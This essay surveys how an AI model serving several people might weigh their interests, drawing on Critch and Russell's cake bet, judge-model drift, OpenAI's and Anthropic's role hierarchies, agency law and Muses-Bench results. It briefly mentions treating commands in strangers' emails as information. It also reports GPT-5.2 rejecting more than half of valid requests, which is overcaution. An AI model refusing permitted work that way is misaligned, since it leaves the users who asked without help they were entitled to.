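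The same measurements work for people. Ana and Ben rank the three outings in the same order, so their conflict rate is zero. Ana and Cleo disagree about every pair of outings. If only Ana and Ben were going, the assistant wouldn't need to weigh one against the other. Once Cleo joins them, the weighting between Ana and Ben can change which outing the assistant picks. With weights of 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 1.4 for Cleo, the lake scores 20.4 and the beach 20.2. Moving half a point of weight from Ben to Ana puts the beach ahead by 21.2 to 20.9, because Ana prefers the lake less strongly than Ben does. Comparing people two at a time can therefore miss a trade-off that appears only in the whole group. Tsoi and Dönmez likewise tested only two objectives at once.

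Qualities and people differ in more important ways. Users with separate conversations can each choose their own weight for brevity, but people who share one result must agree on a setting. Groups also change from one request to the next, so a developer cannot train an adjustable weight for each person in advance. And Cleo could reasonably object to being given a weight of 0.1, while giving brevity that weight wrongs nobody.

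### Alice, Bob and the colour of a cake

Sharing an assistant is worthwhile only if it suits everyone involved. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a couple who might buy a domestic robot together. If they can't agree on how it should treat them, each may buy their own, and the two robots could come into conflict. Critch looks for a deal that would make sharing attractive and finds that, when people have different beliefs, the weight given to each person's interests should not stay fixed.

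*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that will either give the whole cake to one of them or split it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this bet to an even split.

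A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Giving Alice the cake is worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and splitting it is worth 20. Whatever the colour, the robot therefore gives the cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but then either Alice or Bob could expect at most 20.

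Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal assistant must instead choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

where w is a person's starting weight, P is the probability that this person's original beliefs gave to everything the assistant has since observed, and E is the utility that the person would expect from the action. The assistant uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice, and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob. Each person's influence then grows or shrinks according to how well they predicted what the assistant sees.

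Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob gave it 0.1, so his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 27, splitting it 20 and giving it all to Bob 3, so Alice gets the whole cake.

The weights change because Alice and Bob have different beliefs when they make the deal. A promise about what happens to a red cake is worth a lot to Alice, who expects one, and little to Bob. The reverse is true of a green cake. They both gain by trading one promise for the other, and keeping those promises later means changing the weights. If they had the same beliefs, their probabilities would always be equal and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

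### Is the bet fair?

The bet looks worse to an outsider. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 between them, but the cake can have only one colour, so one of them will get 30 and the other nothing. An even split would have given them 40 in total. They both like the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" and argued that it carries less moral force than agreement between people who share the same beliefs.

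The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This rules out the most obvious way to cheat, in which Alice secretly looks at the cake and Bob accepts a bet he is certain to lose. In real groups, some people know more than others, and the rule would transfer influence to them. A company's assistant might come to favour the analyst who sees the sales figures first over colleagues who must guess.

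The shift can also become extreme. If Alice and Bob both treated the colours as independent and three red cakes arrive in a row, her weight becomes 729 times his. The new weights apply to everything the assistant does afterwards, so it would choose an outcome worth 1 point to Alice over one worth 700 to Bob, even in decisions unrelated to cakes. Someone who had been completely certain of a green cake would permanently lose all their weight after the first red one. It is reasonable to make people bear the consequences of a bet they chose, but a teenager's need for privacy doesn't depend on how well he makes predictions.

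Bob must also stay bound by the deal after he loses. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this matters, and that real principals usually remain around and can try to influence their agent. Once Bob sees a red cake, he will want to change the robot's instructions. If he can, Alice has no reason to rely on the deal, so the bet loses its advantage even before the cake arrives.

The rule describes how weights should change under a deal, but the starting weights come from outside the theorem. If Alice starts with 0.95, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, because even a green one leaves her with a weight of about 0.68. The rule suits companies that understand what they are agreeing to when they draw up a joint contract. In a household, the assistant would do better to start by sharing what it knows about the cake, and to settle bets only when people have clearly agreed to them.

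### Judges whose weights drift

Weights can also change unintentionally. Developers who train models to plan for groups usually have no correct answer to compare a plan with, so they use another language model to score it. The judge model has to estimate how well the plan serves each person and set each person's weight, often in a single step.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested how consistently judge models score travel plans. They prepared 60 plans of high, medium and low quality for groups of two, three, five or eight people. They made 55 new versions of each plan, changing the wording, layout or order but keeping the same itinerary and satisfying the same requirements. A consistent judge would give every version of a plan the same score.

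The three judge models did not learn the trade-offs between the parties. One plan covered a weekend trip for a photographer, a traveller with limited mobility and someone with a tight schedule who wanted to see popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed the travellers raised one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Another judge's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 depending on the order. For plans of medium and high quality, the average variance in scores across orders was 0.59 for groups of two and 1.10 for groups of eight. In the larger groups, this was 2.6 times the variance when the judges rescored identical text.

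To find out how much of this came from changing weights, Zheng and colleagues had one judge report a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. The weights shifted between versions even though the travellers and their needs had not changed. Such shifts can change a plan's score. If a plan gives one person a utility of 0.9 and another 0.3, its score with equal weights is 0.60. Moving 0.1 of the weight to the happier person raises the score to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The change of 0.06 is the weight shift times the gap between the two utilities. If both utilities had been 0.6, the shift would have made no difference.

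For n people whose weights fluctuate in the same way and always add up to 1, the variance this adds to the score is

n² / (n − 1) × (variance of each weight) × (variance of utilities across people)

In the example, weights that typically move by 0.1 have a variance of 0.01, and the utilities have a variance of 0.09. The formula gives 4 × 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0036, which is 0.06 squared. Because the result grows with the variance of the utilities, drift adds the most noise to feedback on plans that please some people and fail others, which is where an assistant most needs reliable feedback. The formula doesn't imply that bigger groups always have more noise, because each person's weight is smaller and has less room to move.

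Drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in scores on average, so most of the inconsistency had other sources, such as the judge's estimates of how satisfied each person would be. But the drift sometimes had a large effect. In groups of eight, it moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the typical spread, and by at least 38% of that spread in one case in twenty.

Such errors matter in training because a common method has the model write several plans for each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If there are eight plans and the judge's random errors vary as much as the plans' true quality, a plan whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group's average has about a 14% chance of scoring below the average score.

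### Fixing the weights before scoring

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DecompR, sets the weights before the judge scores a plan. A program reads the request and gives each traveller a difficulty score, which rises with the number and strictness of their requirements and with their conflicts with other travellers. Travellers with higher scores get larger weights. The judge then assesses the plan for each traveller separately, using automated checks where possible, such as whether the plan stays within budget.

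In an example of DecompR's weighting, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Their satisfaction scores for a plan are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. The plan would score 0.72 with equal weights, but DecompR gives it 0.55 because the traveller with the most requirements is the least satisfied.

Fixing the weights made scores steadier in the largest groups. With the same satisfaction scores, the variance for groups of eight fell from 0.96 to 0.75, and equal weights reduced it further, to 0.72. DecompR made almost no difference in groups of two and five. Stability is therefore a reason to fix the weights in advance, but not to prefer these particular weights.

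The researchers then trained copies of one model using different scoring methods and tested them on 650 new travel tasks:

| Scoring method used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Separate scores for general qualities | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| DecompR | **7.07** | **49.8** |

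All the methods improved group utility, but only DecompR also improved fairness. Zheng and colleagues report that its advantage grew on harder tasks. Its lead over the single overall score did grow in fairness, from 3% on easy tasks to 11% on hard ones, but it shrank in group utility, from 11% to 6%.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from fixing the weights, because DecompR also changed how the judge assessed each person. A version with equal weights and the same individual assessments would have separated the two effects. The tests also covered only travel planning, where software can check many of the facts.

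DecompR's weights depend on the moral view that people who would give up the most by joining the group deserve priority. Many people would accept this for a traveller who uses a wheelchair. But the program counts demands instead of measuring sacrifice, so a traveller could gain influence by presenting mild preferences as strict requirements. Zheng and colleagues accept that the weights "may not be uniquely correct". The advantage of the weights is that everyone can see them and object before the assistant chooses a plan.

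### What data could show the right weights?

Past decisions are the most obvious evidence. If the household has often chosen the beach over both the lake and the museum, perhaps its members have been giving Cleo's interests about twice as much weight as anyone else's.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to draw such conclusions systematically. They assume that the decision-maker ranks options by

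(w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

where u is each person's utility, the weights w add up to 1, and the number p sets the kind of rule. At p = 1 this is a weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility. A learning program looks for the values of w and p that best explain the decisions.

Many rules can explain a single decision. The household would choose the beach whether it multiplied everyone's utilities with equal weights or added them with a weight of 2 for Cleo. More decisions can help distinguish between these rules. Pardeshi and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of people, even when some of the comparisons are wrong.

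The researchers tested the method on utilities estimated for 18 people involved in the Pittsburgh food-donation project, but they simulated the decisions. They picked a rule and a set of weights, generated comparisons from them, and checked whether the method could recover the rule and weights. It did this better with more data and less noise, although its estimates of p were less consistent when p was negative, as it is for rules that favour people who are badly off. The test shows that the method can find weights if a decision-maker has been applying some, but not that the charity's real dispatchers had any consistent weights.

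The method also needs utilities that can be compared between people. Without them, the assistant could not learn from any number of past outings whether the household gives Cleo extra priority or just believes that she cares more.

Even if the parties' utilities are comparable, their past compromises may reflect who had the most power. Economists who study families usually interpret the weights on each member's utility this way. *It's complicated* (2026) describes a household's utility as a combination of its members' utilities, weighted in proportion to their bargaining power. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) attributes the weights to "some black box bargaining process" inside the household.

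Some evidence suggests that these weights shift toward people whose income rises. In *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) studied how many hours each partner worked after unexpected wage changes in almost 40,000 couples across 15 European countries, allowing for the effects on the couple's income and wealth. If a couple had fixed their weights permanently when they got together, an earlier rise in one partner's wages should have no further effect on how they share work and leisure. But if the rise had given that partner more power, that partner should now work less and the other should work more.

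Wherever people's own earlier wage rises had a statistically significant effect on their later hours, they worked less. Chiappori and colleagues rejected permanently fixed weights in 11 of the 15 countries. The results fit a model in which couples keep to an agreement until one partner would be better off leaving, then change the weights just enough to make staying worthwhile. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe the weights. The study covered only couples in which both partners worked, and the results for France and Greece were mixed.

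An assistant that learned from such a couple's decisions could conclude that whoever had received a pay rise deserved more consideration. It might then apply that rule to holidays, chores and the thermostat, and present the result as the couple's own idea of fairness. Some couples may think that a pay rise earns a person more leisure, but the assistant couldn't tell them from couples in which the lower earner gave in if it only had records of what they did. The findings also count against relying on the cake bet at home, because they suggest that partners renegotiate when a deal turns out badly enough for one of them.

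Asking people directly which weights they endorse would give better evidence. The assistant could show Cleo that the family's past choices imply a weight below 1.5 for her, and ask her privately whether that seems fair. It could also ask everyone to choose weights before they know what the options are or who will want what. If people who have lost out under a set of weights still defend them, that is stronger evidence than past compromises.

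People may still give different answers, as participants in the food-donation project did about how many votes each role should have. The researchers averaged their answers, which gave every participant an equal say in that number.

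## Can roles and agreed norms replace the weighing of preferences?

People who can't agree on weights may still agree on how an assistant should do its job. A clinic receptionist puts chest pain ahead of a repeat prescription because her job requires it, not because she has calculated how much each patient's time is worth. Most patients accept this even when it means they wait longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose that AI systems follow negotiated norms suited to their roles instead of combined preferences.

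A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road whatever its passengers would prefer. For a general-purpose AI assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It puts their values ahead of a passing request and refuses to harm others on their behalf.

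Developers already train models on standards to some extent. People who rate responses usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. The distinction affects who should prevail. Most users might enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences would favour it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto instead. In the household, Cleo could have a similar veto over her medical notes, which Ana's and Ben's curiosity could not outweigh, however strong it was.

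Some of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to combining preferences matter little to a household. They argue that no system could calculate the best plan for all of humanity, and that no company would have an incentive to build one that served everybody impartially. An assistant for Ana, Ben and Cleo has only nine numbers to combine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that it is far less obvious how to assist several people with conflicting values than how to assist one. They suggest that if the parties can't agree, each can often run a separate assistant, provided that this does little harm to anyone else. But Ana, Ben and Cleo share one car, so their separate assistants would still have to resolve conflicts over it.

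### Principles that people accept for different reasons

Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can each endorse on reflection. A developer who instead built in the moral theory they thought was true would impose it on everyone who disagreed. Studying how people behave would not settle which values to build in, because people can be wrong about what they ought to do. Ana and Ben may both want medical notes kept private, Ana because she considers privacy a right and Ben because he expects leaks to cause quarrels. They can adopt the rule without agreeing on whose reason is better.

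Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for ideas that many traditions already support, such as human rights. The second is to vote, which brings back the problems of aggregation. The third is the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy.

Suppose Ana didn't know whether she would be herself, Ben or Cleo. The lake would give her 6.7 points on average, the beach 6.3 and the museum 5. Harsanyi, who used the same thought experiment, thought a rational person would choose the option with the highest average, which is the lake. Rawls thought people would protect themselves against the worst position, which leads to the museum. Not knowing their position stops people from favouring themselves, but they still have to decide how cautious to be.

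Experiments give Rawls some support. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that helps a group. Those who didn't know their own position chose to prioritize the worst-off member more often than those who did. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning how it affected them. This is a good reason to agree on rules before discussing a particular outing, although a family of three may already know who dislikes the lake, and therefore whom a rule would favor.

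Negotiation takes time, so an assistant can't arrange one for every email. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from *contractualism*, the view that conduct is right if it follows principles that the people affected would agree to under suitable conditions. It proposes that AI systems approximate such agreements with shortcuts, and spend more effort where accuracy matters more. An assistant might follow an existing house rule when it orders groceries, imagine how a short negotiation would go when it moves a dinner, and ask everybody before it sells the car.

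This uses people's time sensibly and resembles how considerate people behave. Its weakness is that Cleo can't turn down an offer that the assistant only imagines making to her, and if it misjudges her answer, she may never find out. The shortcut is therefore safest for decisions that she can easily reverse.

### Agreeing to take turns

Ana and Ben will keep asking for the lake and Cleo for the museum, so the three of them may never agree on a single outing. They could still agree that each of them decides one week in three. Suppose that without any agreement they stay at home, which is worth 2 points a week to each of them. If points add up from week to week, three weeks give these totals:

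| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lake every week | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Each person decides once | 25 | 23 | 7 |
| Lake once, beach twice | 28 | 23 | 7 |
| Museum every week | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Cleo would rather stay at home than go to the lake every week, so she will not agree to that. Taking turns is better for all three than staying at home, and each of them can justify it to the others on the grounds that everyone has an equal say.

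Taking turns has a drawback, though. Nobody ever chooses the beach, because it is nobody's favourite. If the household went to the lake once and the beach twice, Ben and Cleo would do exactly as well as they do by taking turns, and Ana would gain 3 points. The assistant could propose this swap, and Ana could offer to pack the lunches in return. Each person would only have to compare the two plans by their own ratings. The assistant can therefore start from an agreed norm and look for improvements without assigning anyone a weight.

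People can still dispute the norm itself. When each person takes a turn choosing, the household goes to the lake two weeks in three, because it is both Ana's and Ben's favourite. Cleo could argue that they should alternate between the places instead, with the lake one week and the museum the next. Her consent also depends on what happens without a deal. If a week at home were worth 3 points to her, she would get 9 points over three weeks by refusing and only 7 by taking turns, so she could hold out for something better. Someone who hated staying at home would have to accept worse terms.

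### The Habermas Machine

An assistant might also help people reach an agreement. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Google DeepMind researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that fair discussion makes collective decisions legitimate.

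Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's shared view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to select one draft. The members then criticise it in writing, the system produces revised drafts, and the members judge the result.

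The experiments involved 5,734 participants in the UK. In the main comparison, the human mediator was a fellow participant, and people preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. They obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

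A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest win, and ordinary participants are easier to beat than trained mediators. But the machine doesn't have to be much better than a person to be useful, since it can serve thousands of groups at once. The replication shows that the result holds for a more representative group, but because it came from the same team, it doesn't show that other researchers can reproduce the result.

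Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, told the Guardian that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement that affects them disproportionately. She also said that the process gives participants no chance to develop empathy by explaining their feelings to each other. They exchange text with a machine, which is far from the open discussion that Habermas had in mind. Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the system could not check facts or keep a discussion on topic.

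The machine also relies on aggregation, because it uses a voting rule to choose among its drafts. It helps mainly by writing better options to vote on, which is valuable when people disagree less than they think or when one wording can meet several concerns at once.

Agreeing on a statement is also easier than dividing a cost. Ana, Ben and Cleo could all sign "days out should be affordable and fair to everyone". But if petrol and tickets come to $90, each dollar that Cleo saves is a dollar that Ana or Ben must pay. Better wording cannot remove this conflict, and neither can a majority vote, since Ana and Ben could vote to pay nothing and charge Cleo the full amount. Equal shares are an obvious norm, but Cleo might reasonably object to paying $30 to visit a lake that she rated 1. The experiments tested whether people endorsed statements about public policy, so they provide little evidence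 about disputes in which one of the people involved has to pay.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the parties

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude already assign roles to the people their models deal with. Both put the company's own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its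 Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found this order of authority fundamentally unchanged. He also sees a growing contrast between OpenAI, which relies on rules of action, and Anthropic, which relies more on character and virtue. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to treat an operator roughly as a trusted employer and a user roughly as a trusted adult member of the public, though neither unconditionally.

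OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators restrict what users get. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the examples of a shop's assistant that steers customers away from competitors' products and a maths tutor that withholds the answer from a pupil who demands it. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should comply, because the airline may have a good reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays.

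Anthropic also lists protections for users that an operator cannot override. An operator may limit Claude's help but may not make Claude work against its users. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should not manipulate users against their interests, demean them in ways they would not want, or help break consumer or privacy law at their expense.

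OpenAI rules out targeted or large-scale manipulation in every use of its models. It promises easy access to safety-critical information only in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages other developers to provide it too. Otherwise, OpenAI gave developers broad latitude in 2025, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. This is plausible for a shopping app, but a patient can't easily change clinics because of the clinic's assistant, and a teenager usually has no say in which assistant the family buys.

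Both companies give outsiders some protection, but no right to give instructions. If an email from a stranger contains a command, the model should treat it as information. Anthropic wants Claude to still care about people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. OpenAI defines care partly as attention to the circumstances of the people affected. In 2025 it also told its models to consider what third parties would plausibly want when interpreting an instruction, but not to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative. A model that learns of a quarrel between its user and a colleague may advise the user, but it should not write to the colleague without being asked.

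The October revision adds protection for what users confide. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), if a user mentioned her pregnancy in an earlier conversation, the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. Mowshowitz notes that the revision also lets users explicitly set aside the rule about limiting side effects, which nobody could override before. That may make sense when the side effects are limited to the user's own files, but in a shared home they could affect somebody else's.

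Neither company says much about several users of equal rank. In 2025 OpenAI's rule was that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level. This suits one person who has changed their mind, but between two users it favors whoever asks last. The same version required the "original user or developer" to approve any extension of a task, which could give control to whoever spoke to the assistant first. KIberblick reports a new rule that preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, which raises a similar problem. The rule stops an assistant from putting its guesses about what a user wants ahead of the user's request, but in a household it could let Ana's request override everything the assistant has learned about Cleo.

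Anthropic lets operators tell Claude how to prioritise different users. One user might have authority over a project's design, for example, and another over its budget. A short program can rank users' authority by topic in this way. If the operator has set no priorities, Claude must use its judgement. A company that sells a family assistant can't know who should decide what in each home, so it would have to let each family agree on that and set it.

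Written roles also matter only as far as models follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Two equal users with opposite requests would be a good case to add.

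### Serving two sides under agency law

Agency law has rules for dealing with divided loyalty. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control, as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the US rules. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, so the agent may not take secret payments from others, act for the other side of a deal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's benefit. The agent must also pass on information that the principal would want to have.

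The principal can consent to an exception. An agent may serve both sides of a deal if it deals fairly with each, tells each that it also acts for the other, and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect each side's judgement, unless that side already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Consent does not count if the agent obtained it by hiding something important.

Suppose Ben wants to buy Ana's old bicycle, and both ask the shared assistant for advice. Ana has told it privately that she would accept $200, and Ben that he would pay $300. Each figure would affect the other person's judgement, but both are confidential. American law generally excuses an agent from disclosing information when that would breach a superior duty to someone else. The assistant can therefore keep both secrets, but it can't advise Ana to hold out for $300 or Ben to offer $200, because either piece of advice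 would use what one person said in confidence against that person. With their consent, it could propose $250, halfway between their limits. But Ana would then have a reason to claim a minimum of $280, which would raise the price to $290.

So an agent for both sides can carry messages, check facts and suggest compromises, but it can't give either side the partisan advice their own agent would give. For this reason, some US states forbid estate agents to represent both buyer and seller. A shared assistant could follow the same principle by telling Ana and Ben at the start that it will not advise either of them on price.

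Lawyers who represent several clients together face a similar problem with secrets. The American Bar Association advises them to explain at the outset that they will share relevant information among the clients, and that they will have to withdraw if one client insists on keeping something important from the others. A household assistant could explain during setup what it will keep private. Withdrawing is harder for an assistant that also runs the calendar and the locks. If it declined to plan Saturday, Ana would guess that someone had told it a secret.

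Trust law is the closest parallel to the day out, since a trustee often has to look after several beneficiaries who want different things. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many US states have adopted, requires the trustee to act impartially, with due regard to each beneficiary's interests. The trustee has to be fair in light of the trust's terms and purposes, which can mean treating beneficiaries unequally. Whoever wrote the terms can favour one beneficiary, and the trustee has to use judgement where the terms don't settle the matter. Centuries of disputes have not produced a formula for how much Cleo's 1 should count.

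Riedl and Desai argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer scientists have thought hard about how to get an agent to do what its principal wants, but too little about loyalty, disclosure and the third parties an agent deals with. They warn that AI agents that shop for people can have unintended effects. If a merchant pays a fee to the company that runs a shopping agent, a duty of disclosure would at least require the company to tell the user before a purchase. A strict duty of loyalty would require the user's informed consent, and a sentence buried in the terms of service would be a poor way to obtain it.

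Kolt (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025) is more doubtful that the traditional remedies will carry over. People keep human agents loyal by rewarding them well, watching them and suing them when they cheat. These methods may not work on a system whose decisions nobody can interpret and which acts faster and more often than anyone can check. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to settle who is liable for them. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it, not as an agent, so the program owes no legal duties. A legal duty of loyalty would have to fall on a company, which has money to lose, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to place it on the developer, the operator or both.

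Anthropic's instruction about negotiations resembles the ordinary duties of an agent with one principal, which are to be loyal to the principal and honest with the opposing party. The instruction fits when Claude negotiates for Ana against a stranger. When Ana and Ben are both principals, neither is the opposing party, so the conditions for serving two principals are the more useful model.

### Who writes the roles?

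Roles may only let whoever writes them decide whose preferences prevail. A company that ranks operators above users has already decided most disputes between the two. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the company's chain of command as a way of deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. The company then doesn't have to judge each dispute on its merits, but the ranking itself favours some people, and OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own. The public has had little involvement. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules for an earlier release, and the company acknowledged that they did not yet represent a broad range of views.

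The objection is correct, but moving a conflict can still help. People argue about a written rule in the open, before anyone knows which cases it will decide, and they don't have to repeat the argument each time the conflict comes up. They can also find it easier to agree on a few norms than on a common scale for everything they care about, which is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that any agreement will do. Some of the philosophers they draw on require only that everyone gains compared with a fair starting position, while others require a justification that nobody could reasonably reject.

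The difference matters when one person has more power. Suppose Ana and Cleo go out without Ben, and Ana owns the only car. Cleo may accept a rule that Ana decides two weeks in three, because otherwise she would have to stay at home. Both of them gain, but Cleo could still reasonably reject the rule, since an equal say would let her decide every other week. An assistant that enforced the rule would enforce Ana's bargaining position, just as one that learned its weights from a couple's past decisions might reproduce their difference in income. Letting each person reopen the rules privately and at regular intervals would help, as would preventing the assistant's administrator from changing them alone. The developer would have to build in these protections, since the administrator has the least reason to ask for them.

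Some people can't take part in the negotiation. The grandparent with Alzheimer's disease in Miller's family, for example, can't bargain over a rota or knowingly give up a right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow an AI system to follow norms that people *would* agree to, so the family or the assistant could ask what the grandparent would accept. To answer, they would have to estimate how much each arrangement would help or harm the grandparent and how much it would burden everybody else, then decide which burden was too great to ask of anyone. That would mean weighing interests again, and the grandparent couldn't correct their estimates.

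## How do current assistants behave when interests conflict?

When a chief executive wants to halt a project and an engineer wants to continue, a ranking by authority settles the dispute only if the assistant applies it. Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 language models apply such a ranking. In their benchmark, Muses-Bench, a shared assistant should choose the permitted action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities. An action is not permitted if it serves a lower-ranking user's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone higher, or if it shows information to a person who isn't entitled to it.

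The benchmark tests simple cases of this model. When instructions conflict, the highest-ranking user always prevails. A list names the people who may see private data. For meetings, everyone has equal weight, and the assistant must find a time that all required attendees can make. Yang and colleagues set the weights, ranks and lists themselves, and they stress that the benchmark tests compliance with explicit policies, not the general problem of combining preferences. No task requires weighing Ana's 10 against Cleo's 1, so a model with a perfect score might still do that badly.

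Scores run from 0 to 100. The score for choosing instructions falls when the assistant accepts an invalid request or refuses a valid one. If three of five requests are valid and the assistant accepts those three plus one other, it scores 100 × 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or about 86.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness to authorised users | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
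| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | **80.1** | **90.5** |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | **97.3** | **93.4** | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | **97.5** | 62.5 | 82.6 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average of all 26 models. Newer models were not always better. On choosing instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9. GPT-5.2 did badly because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have.

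### When instructions conflict

Almost every model carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by only three percentage points for GLM-5.3.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues makes it less clear that conflict is to blame. They had four models repeat the tasks with only one user's request at a time. For the conflicting tasks, they kept a user with the highest rank, which removed the conflict.

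| Model | Compatible requests, all users | Compatible requests, one user | Conflicting requests, all users | Conflicting requests, top user only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

With all users present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17 points lower on the conflicting tasks than on the compatible ones. With only one user, and therefore no conflict, it still scored 21 points lower. The conflicting tasks were probably harder for some other reason, at least for this model, and GPT-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Conflict seems to have hurt the two weaker models more, since both improved when the competing requests were removed.

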